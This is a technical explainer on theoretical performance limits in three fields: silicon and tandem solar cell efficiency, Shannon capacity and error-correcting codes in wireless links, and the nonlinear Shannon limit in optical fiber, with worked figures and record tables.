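Silicon's band gap is close to ideal, so its limit is 33.0 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for the ideal band gap. Most of the further drop to 29.4 percent comes from Auger recombination, in which an electron falls into a hole and transfers its energy to a third charge instead of emitting a photon. That charge then loses the energy as heat.

Auger recombination matters so much in silicon because silicon emits and absorbs light poorly. An electron at the bottom of silicon's upper energy band has a different momentum from a hole at the top of the lower band. A photon carries almost no momentum, so near the gap silicon can emit or absorb one only with help from a vibration of the crystal. Because emission is slow, most electron–hole pairs in a good cell undergo Auger recombination before they can emit light. Because absorption is weak, the cell also has to be fairly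 thick, which leaves more material where Auger recombination can happen.

A thicker cell absorbs more light but loses more charges, so the best thickness is a compromise. For a cell 110 micrometers thick, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, *Maximum efficiencies and performance limiting factors* (2019) gives a maximum current of 43.3 milliamperes per square centimeter, a maximum voltage of 0.761 volts and a fill factor of 89.2 percent. Multiplied together, these give an efficiency of 29.4 percent. Nearly all the loss compared with the ideal cell in the table above comes from the voltage, which is about 0.1 volts lower. The fill factor is slightly higher than the ideal because Auger recombination rises with roughly the cube of the number of charges, so it falls quickly once the cell starts delivering current.

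The 29.4 percent limit is less certain than Shockley and Queisser's because it depends on measured properties of silicon. *Characterization and optimization of high-efficiency crystalline silicon solar cells* (2024) cites about ten papers that calculate or revise it. The limit also depends on doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements to control silicon's conductivity. *Towards the efficiency limits of silicon solar cells* (2015) reports that the limit is lower for doped silicon because the added charges increase Auger recombination.

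A better way of trapping light could raise the limit. The usual calculation assumes that a rough surface scatters light at random inside the cell. *Upper bounds on broadband absorption* (2024) argues that better-designed surfaces would let a cell only a few tens of micrometers thick absorb enough light. According to the paper, such a cell would have less Auger recombination and gain more than 0.02 volts, which should raise the limit above 30 percent. This is plausible, since 0.02 volts is 2.6 percent of 0.761 volts and would raise the limit from 29.4 to about 30.2 percent. Companies still use the older figure. When the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced its 28.29 percent cell in September 2026, it put the cell at 96.2 percent of the theoretical limit (苏 2026, *28.29%！隆基绿能晶硅电池转换效率再破世界纪录*, Shaanxi Daily), which implies a limit of 29.4 percent.

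Other company announcements make silicon's limit easy to confuse with the general one. In a July 2026 release about a two-material cell, LONGi (2026) gives 33.7 percent as the limit for single-junction cells, meaning those with one band gap, without mentioning silicon's lower limit. A company release carried by the news agency AAP in 2023 made the same comparison. The 33.7 percent figure is correct, but a reader who applies it to silicon would think that the best silicon cells could still gain 5.4 percentage points, when they can gain only about 1.1.

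### Silicon records since 1999

The first four results below are independently measured and come from *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025). The January and April 2026 figures come from PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*, and the latest comes from *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency* (Casey, 2026).

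| Date | Efficiency | Share of the 29.4% limit | Percentage points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | 25.0% | 85% | 4.4 |
| October 2022 | 26.8% | 91% | 2.6 |
| September 2024 | 27.4% | 93% | 2.0 |
| January 2025 | 27.8% | 95% | 1.6 |
| January 2026 | 28.04% | 95% | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 28.13% | 96% | 1.3 |
| September 2026 | 28.29% | 96% | 1.1 |

The University of New South Wales made the 1999 cell and LONGi made all the others. The Institute for Solar Energy Research Hamelin (ISFH) in Germany certified every LONGi result in the table.

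Progress sped up as silicon approached its limit. The record efficiency rose by about 0.08 percentage points a year between 1999 and 2022, and by about 0.38 points a year after that. The record cells also grew, from 4 square centimeters in 1999 to 274 in 2022. The faster pace cannot last, because at 0.38 points a year silicon would reach its limit of 29.4 percent in about three years.

A few hours before LONGi announced an efficiency of 28.13 percent in April, its rival Trina Solar claimed the record with a 28.0 percent cell of a different design, according to pv magazine's *Longi announces world record efficiency of 28.13% for silicon solar cell* (2026).

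These records differ by less than the uncertainty of the measurements. Green and colleagues list the earlier LONGi results with an uncertainty of 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points, and the three records of 2026 span 0.25 points. Errors common to all of ISFH's measurements would largely cancel in comparisons between cells, so the order of the records is probably more reliable than their exact values. If the latest cell has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, its efficiency could be from 95 to 98 percent of the limit.

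The remaining losses come from several sources. The January 2025 cell reached 98.5 percent of the ideal current, 97.9 percent of the ideal voltage and 98.1 percent of the ideal fill factor. Eliminating any one shortfall would raise its efficiency by only about half a percentage point. LONGi's recent cells have both electrical contacts on the back, so no metal lines shade the front.

### From a record cell to a solar panel

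A solar panel, or module, is less efficient than its cells because some of its area lies between the cells or under the frame, the glass reflects and absorbs some light, and the wiring has resistance. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, which describes Version 68 of the efficiency tables, lists a large LONGi silicon cell at 28.1 percent and a 1.9-square-meter module at 26.4 percent. A panel that LONGi launched in June 2026 is 25.2 percent efficient, according to PV Tech.

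The area tested also affects the measured efficiency. The laboratories measured both the 28.1 percent cell and the 26.4 percent module with a mask shading the edges, where cells perform worse. The best silicon cell measured without a mask in Version 68 reached 27.8 percent. Martin Green, who leads the group behind the tables, told pv magazine that unmasked measurements are more sensible for comparing silicon cells made in different ways.

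Small gains in efficiency save money because a panel needs the same glass, frame, land and labor whatever its output. According to 苏's report, each percentage point cuts cost by more than 5 percent. That seems too high for today's cells. Going from 28 to 29 percent yields 3.6 percent more electricity, which would cut the cost per watt by at most about 3.4 percent if nothing else changes. Cost per watt can also fall for other reasons, and it has no comparable theoretical limit.

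### Tandem cells

In November 2023, LONGi announced a cell with an efficiency of 33.9 percent, just above the Shockley–Queisser limit for a single junction. The limit doesn't apply to this cell because it is a tandem, with two stacked junctions. No single-junction cell has passed the limit. The most efficient one in the 2025 tables was a gallium arsenide cell at 29.1 percent.

The upper layer of a silicon tandem is a perovskite, a crystal whose band gap chemists can adjust by changing its ingredients. It has a wider gap than silicon, so it absorbs the high-energy photons and lets the rest through to the silicon below. Each blue photon produces an electron at the perovskite's higher voltage, so less of its energy turns into heat.

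A rough calculation shows how much a tandem improves on silicon alone. The best perovskite cell larger than one square centimeter in the 2025 tables reached 1.20 volts, and the best silicon cell reached 0.745. The usual tandem connects the two layers in series, so their voltages add up to about 1.95 volts, 2.6 times that of silicon alone. The same current has to flow through both layers, which works best if each absorbs about half of the usable photons. Half the current at 2.6 times the voltage is 1.3 times the power, which would raise the efficiency of a 27.8 percent silicon cell to about 36 percent.

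In July 2026, LONGi announced a record efficiency of 35.5 percent for a tandem cell, certified by the European Solar Test Installation. The tandem record had risen by about 0.6 percentage points a year since November 2023, faster than the record for silicon cells. LONGi puts the theoretical limit for this kind of tandem at up to 43 percent, and other estimates for two-junction cells range from about 42 to 45 percent. The record is about 83 percent of LONGi's figure, slightly less than the share of its own limit that silicon had reached in 1999.

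### Other ways past the limit

Each added junction raises the limit by less than the one before. Three junctions have a limit of about 49 percent in ordinary sunlight, and an unlimited number would reach 68.7 percent. A five-junction cell in the tables reached 38.8 percent in 2013, using costly crystals of the kind that power satellites.

Concentrating sunlight recovers some of the voltage that a cell loses by emitting light in all directions. Concentrating it by a factor of 1,000 adds 0.0259 × ln(1,000), or about 0.18 volts. At the maximum concentration of about 46,000, the efficiency limit for a single-junction cell rises to just over 40 percent. A four-junction cell under concentrated light reached 47.6 percent in 2022. Concentrators must follow the sun and cannot focus scattered light from a cloudy sky, which limits where they are useful.

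An unlimited stack of junctions under fully concentrated sunlight has the highest limit, 86.8 percent. Carnot's formula gives 95 percent between 6,000 and 300 kelvin, but the stack falls short of that because it has to emit some light back toward the sun.

Singlet fission avoids the assumption that each photon produces only one electron-hole pair. In certain organic molecules, the energy of one photon splits between two excited states, each of which can release an electron. *A Silicon-Singlet Fission Parallel Tandem Solar Cell Exceeding 100% External Quantum Efficiency* (2015) describes a device that produced more than one electron per photon at some wavelengths. Energy is still conserved because each electron carries only part of the photon's energy.

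A cell could also collect its charges before they cool, but it would have to be very fast. According to Guillemoles and colleagues, the charges cool within about ten trillionths of a second, while collecting them usually takes at least a billionth of a second, which is a hundred times as long.

Concentration reduces the voltage loss, the smallest of the three losses in the table of where the energy goes. The other approaches target the photons that pass through the cell or the excess energy that becomes heat. These two losses together account for more than half of the energy in sunlight. Reducing other losses would gain little, because emitted light and the unavoidable Carnot loss together take no more than 5 percent of the incoming energy for any reasonable band gap, according to the review *Singlet Fission Photovoltaics* (2022).

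### What holds tandems back

Tandem cells lose much of their advantage when manufacturers make them larger. The results in Version 68 of the tables, as pv magazine gives them, are:

| Tandem device | Area | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Small cell | 1 cm² | 35.2% |
| Large cell | 261 cm² | 34.3% |
| Small module | 0.17 m² | 31.4% |
| Large module | 1.7 m² | 29.4% |

The large module is 14 percent less efficient than the large cell, compared with a drop of about 6 percent for silicon. Even so, its efficiency equals the theoretical limit for a silicon cell, and it produces 11 percent more power per square meter than the best silicon module.

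Perovskite cells without silicon also lose efficiency at larger sizes. The best perovskite cell in the tables reached 28.0 percent, almost as good as silicon, but its area was only 0.05 square centimeters. The best perovskite module of 0.72 square meters reached 19.3 percent. Makers have to deposit a very thin, uniform layer over the whole panel, and defects in one area can drain current from the rest.

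Durability is the other obstacle. Moisture, heat and light can damage perovskites, while silicon panels last for decades. Green and colleagues mark the perovskite cells in their 2025 tables as "initial performance" or "stability not investigated," but they report an amorphous silicon cell's efficiency after 1,000 hours of light at 50 °C. A new perovskite cell's record efficiency is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity it would produce over its life. If the large tandem module's output fell by 2 percent a year relative to a silicon module's, the tandem would lose its 11 percent lead in less than six years.

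Manufacturers are starting to test tandems at a larger scale. In November 2026, PV Tech reported that the French research institute IPVF and the manufacturer Voltec Solar had opened Europe's first pilot line for four-terminal tandem modules. In this design each layer has its own pair of terminals, so the two layers don't have to carry the same current. If the perovskite degrades, the silicon underneath can keep working at its best current.

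## Communication links and Shannon's capacity

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory sets a limit on how fast a noisy link can carry data reliably, and engineers took about half a century to find codes that come close to it. In simulation, the best codes need less than 1 percent more power than the theoretical minimum. Data rates have kept rising anyway, because the limit applies to a single channel of a given width, and engineers have found ways to use more and wider channels.

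### Shannon's theorem

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. Below it, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above it, no code can. For a channel with steady random noise, equally strong at all frequencies, the capacity is

C = B log₂(1 + SNR).

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the band of frequencies the signal occupies. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise.

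At an SNR of 100, a link can carry at most log₂(101) ≈ 6.66 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Doubling the signal power raises this limit to 7.65, and each further doubling adds about one more bit. Extra power is therefore an inefficient way to speed up a link that already has a strong signal, but on a very weak link, doubling the power almost doubles the data rate.

The formula has a geometric explanation. A block of n measurements of the signal can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Noise shifts the point in a random direction, but over a long block the total noise energy hardly varies, so the received point lies close to the surface of a sphere around the point sent. If the signal has power S and the noise has power N, that sphere has a radius of √(nN), and all the received points lie within a larger sphere of radius √(n(S + N)). Volume grows as the nth power of the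 radius, so the large sphere has room for about (1 + S/N)^(n/2) small ones. Each small sphere can represent a different message, so a block can carry (n/2) log₂(1 + S/N) bits, or ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per measurement. A channel of bandwidth B allows 2B independent measurements a second, which gives Shannon's capacity of B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second.

Shannon also showed that when the blocks are long, choosing the points at random works almost as well as the best possible arrangement. But the receiver then has to compare what it received with every possible message, and a block carrying only 100 bits could hold any of about 10³⁰ messages. The proof showed that good codes exist "without exhibiting any specific" one (Arıkan 2008, *Channel polarization*), and it gave no practical way to decode them.

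### How codes correct errors

The simplest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. If noise flips 1 percent of the bits, the vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, but two thirds of the transmission is redundant. Richard Hamming, Shannon's colleague at Bell Labs, found a more efficient code that adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in a particular group of bits even. If noise flips one of the seven bits, the combination of failed checks identifies it.

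Long blocks make redundancy more efficient because the share of flipped bits varies less from block to block. If noise flips 1 percent of bits, a block of 100 bits has one error on average, but about 8 percent of blocks have three or more. A block of 10,000 bits has 100 errors on average and almost never more than 150. A code for the long block therefore only needs to correct about 50 percent more errors than the average, whereas correcting three times the average isn't enough for the short block.

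A receiver should also keep track of how certain each bit is. Rounding every measurement to 0 or 1 before decoding discards the difference between a clear signal and a doubtful one. The typical loss is 2 to 3 decibels, according to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006).

Decibels (dB) express a ratio r as 10 log₁₀ r, so 3 dB is a factor of two and 1 dB is an increase of 26 percent. A link carrying η bits per second per hertz needs an SNR of at least 2^η − 1. Its gap to Shannon's limit is the SNR it actually needs divided by that minimum.

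### Half a century of smaller gaps

Space probes were the first to use the most powerful codes because they have little power but plenty of bandwidth, and the receiver on Earth can be as complex as needed. The Pioneer 9 mission of 1968 used a convolutional code, which computes check bits from a sliding window of recent data. Voyager's 1977 system combined a convolutional code with a second code that corrected the errors left by the first.

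| Scheme | Conditions | Gap to the limit | Power relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coding | 1 bit in 100,000 wrong | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| Pioneer 9, 1968 | 1 bit in 200 wrong | about 1.9 dB | 1.5 times |
| Voyager, 1977 | 1 bit in 100,000 wrong | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 1 bit in 100,000 wrong, data shuffled in blocks of 65,536 bits | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001 | 1 bit in a million wrong, blocks of 10 million bits, simulated | 0.04 dB | 1.009 times |
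| Low-density parity-check code, 2001 | Infinitely long blocks, calculated | 0.0045 dB | 1.001 times |

Pioneer's gap looks smaller than Voyager's only because Pioneer's designers accepted far more errors. Pioneer's gap is calculated from the 3.3 dB gain over uncoded transmission that Costello and Forney report. The gaps in the last two rows are relative to the limit for two-valued signals, which is about 0.2 dB higher than the general limit at this data rate. By that measure, the turbo code's gap was 0.5 dB.

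Progress toward the limit was uneven, and experts misjudged it. At a 1971 workshop in Florida, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave a talk that became famous for declaring coding dead. Irwin Jacobs, who was in the audience, held up a small integrated circuit and called it the future of coding. Costello and Forney think Weldon was right that the algebraic codes then dominating the field had reached diminishing returns. But other kinds of codes had room to improve, and by 2006 electronics had become about a million times faster.

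The breakthrough came in 1993, when Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*. Many researchers assumed the results contained a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed them within a year. A turbo encoder sends the data with two sets of check bits, shuffling the data before computing the second set. At the receiver, one decoder uses the first set to estimate the probability that each bit is a 1. A second decoder refines these estimates using the other set, then returns them for another round. Each decoder passes on only the information it has added, because its own earlier estimates could otherwise return and be mistaken for independent evidence. The work per round grows in proportion to block length, which makes long blocks practical.

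Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes use the same principle. Each check covers only a few bits, and the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks until the bits satisfy every check. Robert Gallager invented the codes and this decoding method in the early 1960s, but they were too complicated for the electronics of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for 30 years.

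Low-density parity-check codes were rediscovered in the 1990s. *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) showed how to calculate the threshold for a family of these codes, which is the data rate below which errors become as rare as desired when the blocks are long enough. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) used this kind of calculation to find the code 0.0045 dB from the limit, in which some bits take part in two checks and others in as many as 8,000. The 0.04 dB gap, for a simpler code with finite blocks, is the better guide to what a working decoder could do.

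Arıkan proved in 2008 that practical codes, called polar codes, can reach capacity on every channel that carries two symbols and treats them alike. None of the earlier work had proved this for ordinary noisy channels. Take a channel that erases half of all bits, and use it twice to send two bits, a and b. The first transmission carries a 1 if a and b differ and a 0 if they match, and the second carries b. The receiver can work out a only if both transmissions arrive, which happens 25 percent of the time. Once it knows a, it can get b from either transmission, so it succeeds 75 percent of the time. Applying the same step to two 25 percent channels and to two 75 percent channels gives probabilities of 6, 44, 56 and 94 percent. The average stays at 50 percent, but after many rounds nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts data in the good positions and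 fixed bits in the rest.

Encoding and decoding a block of N bits takes a number of steps proportional to N log N. Arıkan's bound on the probability of a failed block shrinks slowly, as N^(−1/4), so halving the bound requires a block 16 times as long.

3G and 4G mobile networks used turbo codes. 5G uses LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control messages. Wi-Fi also uses LDPC codes.

### What still separates real links from the limit

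In *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that data rates in drive tests of 5G cells were close to the capacity formula after allowing for overhead. The tests covered only places with strong signals. In a typical setup, overhead reduces the download rate to about 58 percent of the theoretical rate, because downloads get about 75 percent of the time, control signals take 3/14 of that, and gaps between channels take 1.7 percent of the bandwidth. Much of the reduction comes from the time phones need to send data.

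Real messages have limited length. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, showed that the best rate for a block of n symbols is about

R = C − √(V/n) Q⁻¹(ε),

where R and C are in bits per symbol and ε is the acceptable probability that the block fails. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability ε, such as 3.09 for one in 1,000. V, the channel's dispersion, measures how much the information that gets through varies from symbol to symbol. The formula in TU Berlin's *The Finite Blocklength Regime* gives V = 2.08 for a radio channel with an SNR of 100, where C is 6.66.

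| Symbols per block | Rate given up, 1 failure in 1,000 | Rate given up, 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Getting ten times closer to capacity takes blocks 100 times as long, and longer blocks mean more delay. A 10-million-bit block on a link that sends a million bits a second takes ten seconds to arrive, which is too long for a phone call. Shannon's limit applies to reliable communication, so a sender using short blocks can exceed capacity by accepting frequent failures, as *Goodput Maximization with Quantized Feedback in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (2022) points out.

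Decoding also takes energy and chip area, and gaining the last fractions of a decibel takes the most. The V.34 telephone modem standard of 1994 offered two optional codes. The first gained 0.3 dB but required four times the decoding work, and the second gained a further 0.15 dB but required four times the work of the first. Designers of 6G, due around 2030, are concentrating on reducing the decoding work. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) describes plans for a new LDPC design for speeds above 6 gigabits per second. In simulations by Shafi and colleagues, one such design matched the 5G code with about a third less computation, or needed 0.55 dB less signal for the same computation.

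5G also falls short of capacity because it chooses each symbol from a square grid of points and uses all the points equally often. Reaching capacity requires using low-power points more often. At high data rates the loss is up to 1.53 dB, or about half a bit out of 6.66 at an SNR of 100. Shafi and colleagues recovered 1.0 to 1.4 dB in simulations with grids of 256 or more points. 6G will still be based on using the points equally often, according to Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*, although studies of alternatives continue.

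Wireless signals also fade as people move and reflections cancel out. Suppose the SNR is 100 half the time and 10 the other half. A transmitter that adjusts its rate to each condition averages 5.06 bits per second per hertz, compared with 5.81 on a steady link with the same average power. A transmitter with a fixed rate of 5 bits per second per hertz fails whenever the signal is weak. Adjusting the rate requires up-to-date measurements of the channel, usually made by sending known symbols, called pilots, in time that could carry data. Receivers based on neural networks can reduce the time spent on pilots. In one simulation without pilots, a neural receiver and a learned set of signal points came within 0.2 dB of a receiver with perfect channel information.

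### More bandwidth, smaller cells and more antennas

Better coding can now add little, so engineers have turned to the terms in Shannon's formula, such as bandwidth. The widest mid-band 5G channel is 100 megahertz, and 6G will allow 400. At an SNR of 100, a 100-megahertz channel can carry 666 megabits per second. Widening it to 400 megahertz lets in four times as much noise, so the same transmitter power gives an SNR of only 25, but capacity still rises to 1,880 megabits per second. Quadrupling the power in the original channel would raise capacity to only 865 megabits per second.

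Even unlimited bandwidth would not give unlimited capacity. If P is the received power and N₀ is the noise power per hertz, the formula becomes

C = B log₂(1 + P/(N₀B)),

which approaches P/(N₀ ln 2) as B grows. In the example, that is about 14,400 megabits per second. Long before then, a network would run out of spectrum.

Smaller cells let a network reuse the same spectrum. Replacing one cell with four can give each user about four times the bandwidth, because a quarter as many people share it. Users also tend to be closer to a transmitter. Shafi and colleagues report that the ratio of signal to noise and interference typically ranges from −6 to 30 dB across a cell. By Shannon's formula, that allows 0.3 bits per second per hertz at the edge and 10 at the best spot, a far larger difference than any remaining improvement in codes. But neighboring cells interfere with one another, and raising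 the power everywhere doesn't help because it raises the interference too.

Several antennas at each end can create several channels in the same band, just as a tandem solar cell adds a second junction. With M transmitting and N receiving antennas, the capacity is

C = B log₂ det(I + ρHH*).

H is a table of N rows and M columns describing the strength and timing of the path between each pair of antennas, and H* is its conjugate transpose. I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ρ is the SNR that one transmitting antenna would produce over a path of unit strength. This version of the formula assumes the antennas share the power equally. At high SNR, capacity grows in proportion to the number of distinguishable paths, which cannot exceed the smaller of M and N.

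With four antennas at each end, equally strong paths, and the same total power that gave a single pair an SNR of 100, a link's capacity depends on how much the paths differ. If they differ enough for the receiver to separate four streams perfectly, the link can carry 4 × 6.66, or 26.6 bits per second per hertz. If all the paths are identical, the antennas only strengthen a single stream, and capacity is 8.65. In real surroundings, capacity falls between the two. In the 5G drive tests, phones received three streams much more often than four, even where the signal was strong.

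A base station with many antennas can also serve several phones at once by aiming a different stream at each. Shafi and colleagues simulated a city network for users with good reception.

| Arrangement | Download speed (megabits per second) |
|---|---|
| One antenna at each end | 36 |
| Up to four streams to one user | 78 |
| Up to 12 streams shared among users | 120 (combined) |
| Three cooperating sets of antennas | 150 (combined) |

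Four streams roughly doubled the speed instead of quadrupling it. Light traffic lowered the combined figures, because on average fewer than 1.4 users were active at once.

To send separate streams, the base station must know the paths accurately. It can learn them from pilots that the phones transmit, so the number of pilots depends on the number of phones, not the number of base station antennas. But a phone's weak signal is hard to measure from the edge of a cell, phones in different cells reuse the same pilots, and the measurements go out of date as people move. Spreading the antennas over several sites creates more distinct paths, but the sites must stay precisely synchronized and need fast connections, usually optical fiber. The capacity of fiber is harder to calculate because strong signals distort themselves in the glass.

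## Optical fiber and the nonlinear Shannon limit

In Shannon's formula, raising the signal power always raises capacity, though with diminishing returns. But in glass fiber, raising the power past a certain point reduces the data rate that conventional equipment can achieve, because intense light changes the glass it travels through. Engineers call the maximum rate the nonlinear Shannon limit. They still disagree about whether it is a true limit, and nobody knows the exact capacity of a fiber.

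### Why more light stops helping

According to Communications of the ACM, the data rate of a single fiber grew by about 50 percent a year between the 1970s and about 2016, for a total increase of a factor of 10 million. Since the 1990s, a fiber has usually carried many beams of slightly different wavelengths, each with its own stream of data. On a long route, an amplifier every 80 kilometers or so restores the light's strength but also adds a little noise.

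Glass slows light down, and it slows intense light slightly more. This is the Kerr effect. The refractive index, which determines how fast light travels in the glass, is

n = n₀ + n₂I,

where I is the intensity and n₂ is a very small constant. The extra delay shifts the phase of the light wave, meaning the timing of its crests. Over hundreds of kilometers, the tiny shifts add up. Modern systems store data partly in the phase, so the shifts corrupt it.

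The beams also disturb one another. Each beam's brightness varies with the data it carries, and these variations shift the phase of every other beam in the fiber. A receiver for one beam doesn't have access to the data on the others, so it cannot easily undo the shifts, and they act like noise.

This Kerr noise grows much faster than the signal. The disturbance to a wave is proportional to the wave's own amplitude times the intensity of the light around it, and intensity is amplitude squared. If all the beams get stronger together, the amplitude of the disturbance grows as the cube of the signal's amplitude, so its power grows as the cube of the signal's power. The Gaussian-noise model adds this to the noise from the amplifiers:

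SNR = P / (N + ηP³).

P is the power of one channel, N is the total amplifier noise, and η measures the strength of the Kerr effect on that link. The model treats the Kerr noise as Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the kind used in Shannon's formula. This is reasonable on long links because different wavelengths travel at slightly different speeds, which smears the pulses into one another until the signal looks random.

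The best power is the one that minimizes 1/SNR, which is N/P + ηP². Setting the derivative to zero gives −N/P² + 2ηP = 0, or

ηP³ = N/2.

The signal is therefore clearest when the Kerr noise is half the amplifier noise. Suppose N is 0.02 milliwatts and η is 0.01 per square milliwatt.

| Power (mW) | Kerr noise (mW) | SNR | Capacity (bits/s/Hz) | Capacity without the Kerr effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
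| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 12.4 | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.00125 | 23.5 | 4.62 | 4.70 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 33.3 | 5.10 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 20.0 | 4.39 | 6.66 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.1 | 2.82 | 7.65 |

Light can vibrate in two perpendicular directions, called polarizations, and each can carry its own data. If the table describes one polarization, the fiber's highest total across both is 10.2 bits per second per hertz.

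Better glass raises the peak only slightly. Substituting the best power into the formula gives

highest SNR = (4 / (27ηN²))^(1/3).

Because of the cube root, halving η raises the SNR by only 26 percent, which adds about a third of a bit. Doubling the link's length doubles both N and η, which leaves the best power unchanged and halves the SNR. Each doubling of distance therefore reduces capacity by almost one bit in each polarization.

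The model is approximate, but it predicts the best power well. *A Simple and Effective Closed-Form GN-Model Correction Formula* (2014) reports that it can overestimate Kerr noise by several decibels near the start of a link, where the pulses have not yet smeared together. Because the formula for the best power takes a cube root, a 1 dB error in the Kerr noise shifts the predicted best power by only a third of a decibel. Pilori (2026), in *Nonlinear Interference Estimation in Coherent Optical Systems*, notes that the rule of one half is strictly valid only for uniform links but works fairly well on others.

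### From a theoretical peak to the capacity crunch

Mitra and Stark of Bell Labs calculated in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* (2001) that capacity would rise with power, peak and then fall. They treated the light in the other channels as a random disturbance of the glass. Their formula for the best power is the one above with η replaced by 1/I₀², where I₀ is the intensity at which the Kerr effect becomes serious. For 100 channels on a typical link of the time, I₀ was 32 milliwatts. The calculated peak was several bits per second per hertz, while the systems then in use were only approaching 1.

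They were not the first. Secondini and Forestieri, in *Scope and Limitations of the Nonlinear Shannon Limit*, credit earlier work with the essentials of both the limit and the Gaussian-noise model. That work was set out in detail in a German doctoral thesis, but went almost unnoticed for nearly two decades.

René-Jean Essiambre and colleagues at Bell Labs produced the best-known estimate in 2010. They simulated the fiber in detail instead of simplifying its equations, and tried to find good signals to send through it. Interference between channels was again the main obstacle. About six years later, Essiambre told Communications of the ACM that the calculated limit for certain networks was already quite close.

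By then, researchers were warning of a "capacity crunch." *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* (Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues, 2016) dates the term to around 2010. Demand had grown by almost 40 percent a year since 1999, doubling about every two years, and better equipment on the same fibers had met most of it. Once those fibers were full, operators would have to install more.

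Researchers worried about energy use as much as fiber capacity. In *Performance limits in optical communications due to fiber nonlinearity*, Ellis, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) estimated that energy efficiency was improving by only 20 percent a year. If traffic grows by 40 percent a year and each joule carries 20 percent more data, energy use grows by about 17 percent a year. Communications already used 1 to 2 percent of the world's energy. At that growth rate, within 25 to 30 years they would use as much energy as the whole world did at the time of the paper. Ellis and colleagues expected something, such as the growth in demand, to change before then.

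Networks did not run out of capacity, because operators could light spare fibers or lay new ones. Traffic kept growing, though by most estimates more slowly than 40 percent a year. Spare fiber was plentiful because the industry had laid far too much during the boom that ended around 2001.

The warning about single fibers was more accurate. Around 2016, a typical system carried 8 terabits (trillion bits) per second, and growth of 40 percent a year would have brought that to about 230 by 2026. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned group's laboratory, quoted in 周 (2026), *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录*, puts the ceiling for standard commercial fiber at about 100 terabits per second. That ceiling assumes the two usual wavelength bands, which total about 10 terahertz, so it corresponds to about 10 bits per second per hertz.

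There is little independent data on how close commercial long-haul systems come to the nonlinear limit. Essiambre worked for a company that sells network equipment, but university researchers have reached similar conclusions. In 2016, Ellis and colleagues saw little room to increase each channel's capacity significantly without major innovations. Secondini and Forestieri, who doubt that the limit is fundamental, agreed that many experimental systems could approach it and that none had exceeded it.

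### Is it a true limit?

Secondini and Forestieri argue that the calculated peak is a limit of one type of receiver, not of the fiber. The calculations assume a receiver that treats Kerr noise as random and considers each symbol separately. But much of this noise follows from the transmitted data by a known equation, and a receiver that exploited this could do better, so the peak is only a lower bound on capacity. They attribute the agreement among different groups' estimates, which seemed to confirm the limit, to shared assumptions.

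The falling part of the curve cannot describe true capacity, because a transmitter allowed to use 4 milliwatts can also use 1. In the worked example, it would then achieve 5.10 bits per second per hertz instead of 2.82.

Kramer, Yousefi and Kschischang (2015), in *Upper Bound on the Capacity of a Cascade*, proved that a standard model of fiber cannot carry more than log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second per hertz, where the SNR counts only amplifier noise. Their proof divides the fiber into many short steps. In each step, the Kerr effect rotates the signal's phase by an amount that depends on the signal's strength, and the different wavelengths drift apart. Neither process changes the signal's total energy or entropy, so only the amplifier noise affects them. The received energy is therefore the transmitted energy plus the noise energy, which sets a maximum on the received signal's entropy. Once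 the message is known, the remaining uncertainty is at least the entropy of the noise. Subtracting this minimum from the maximum entropy gives Shannon's formula for a link without the Kerr effect.

In the example, capacity at 4 milliwatts is therefore between 5.10 and 7.65. At 0.25 milliwatts, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 3.74 and 3.75. Above the best power, each doubling of power widens the gap by about one bit. In the lecture *Bounds on the Capacity of Optical Fiber Channels*, Kramer (2016) called the upper bound "likely extremely loose" at high SNR, but better than an upper bound of infinity.

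The bound also depends on how bandwidth is defined. The Kerr effect creates new frequencies, so a signal's bandwidth can grow as it travels. Kramer and colleagues divide the data rate by the greatest bandwidth the signal reaches. Dividing by the bandwidth at the transmitter gives a higher figure, which could exceed the bound.

Theorists have not closed the gap. *Spectral Efficiency Expression for the Non-Linear Schrödinger Channel* (2025) still describes the ultimate limits of fiber as unknown. In *Capacity Bounds for Optical Interference Channels Subject to Average Power Constraints*, Ramachandran (2026) calculated capacity in a simplified model where the receiver no longer treats interference as noise, and found no peak. One user did best when all the others sent light of constant brightness, which causes a steady phase shift that the receiver can remove. But the others then send no data,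 so users have to take turns. The model also breaks down at high power, where it allows capacity to grow three times as fast as in Shannon's formula. Ramachandran attributes this to the model not conserving energy.

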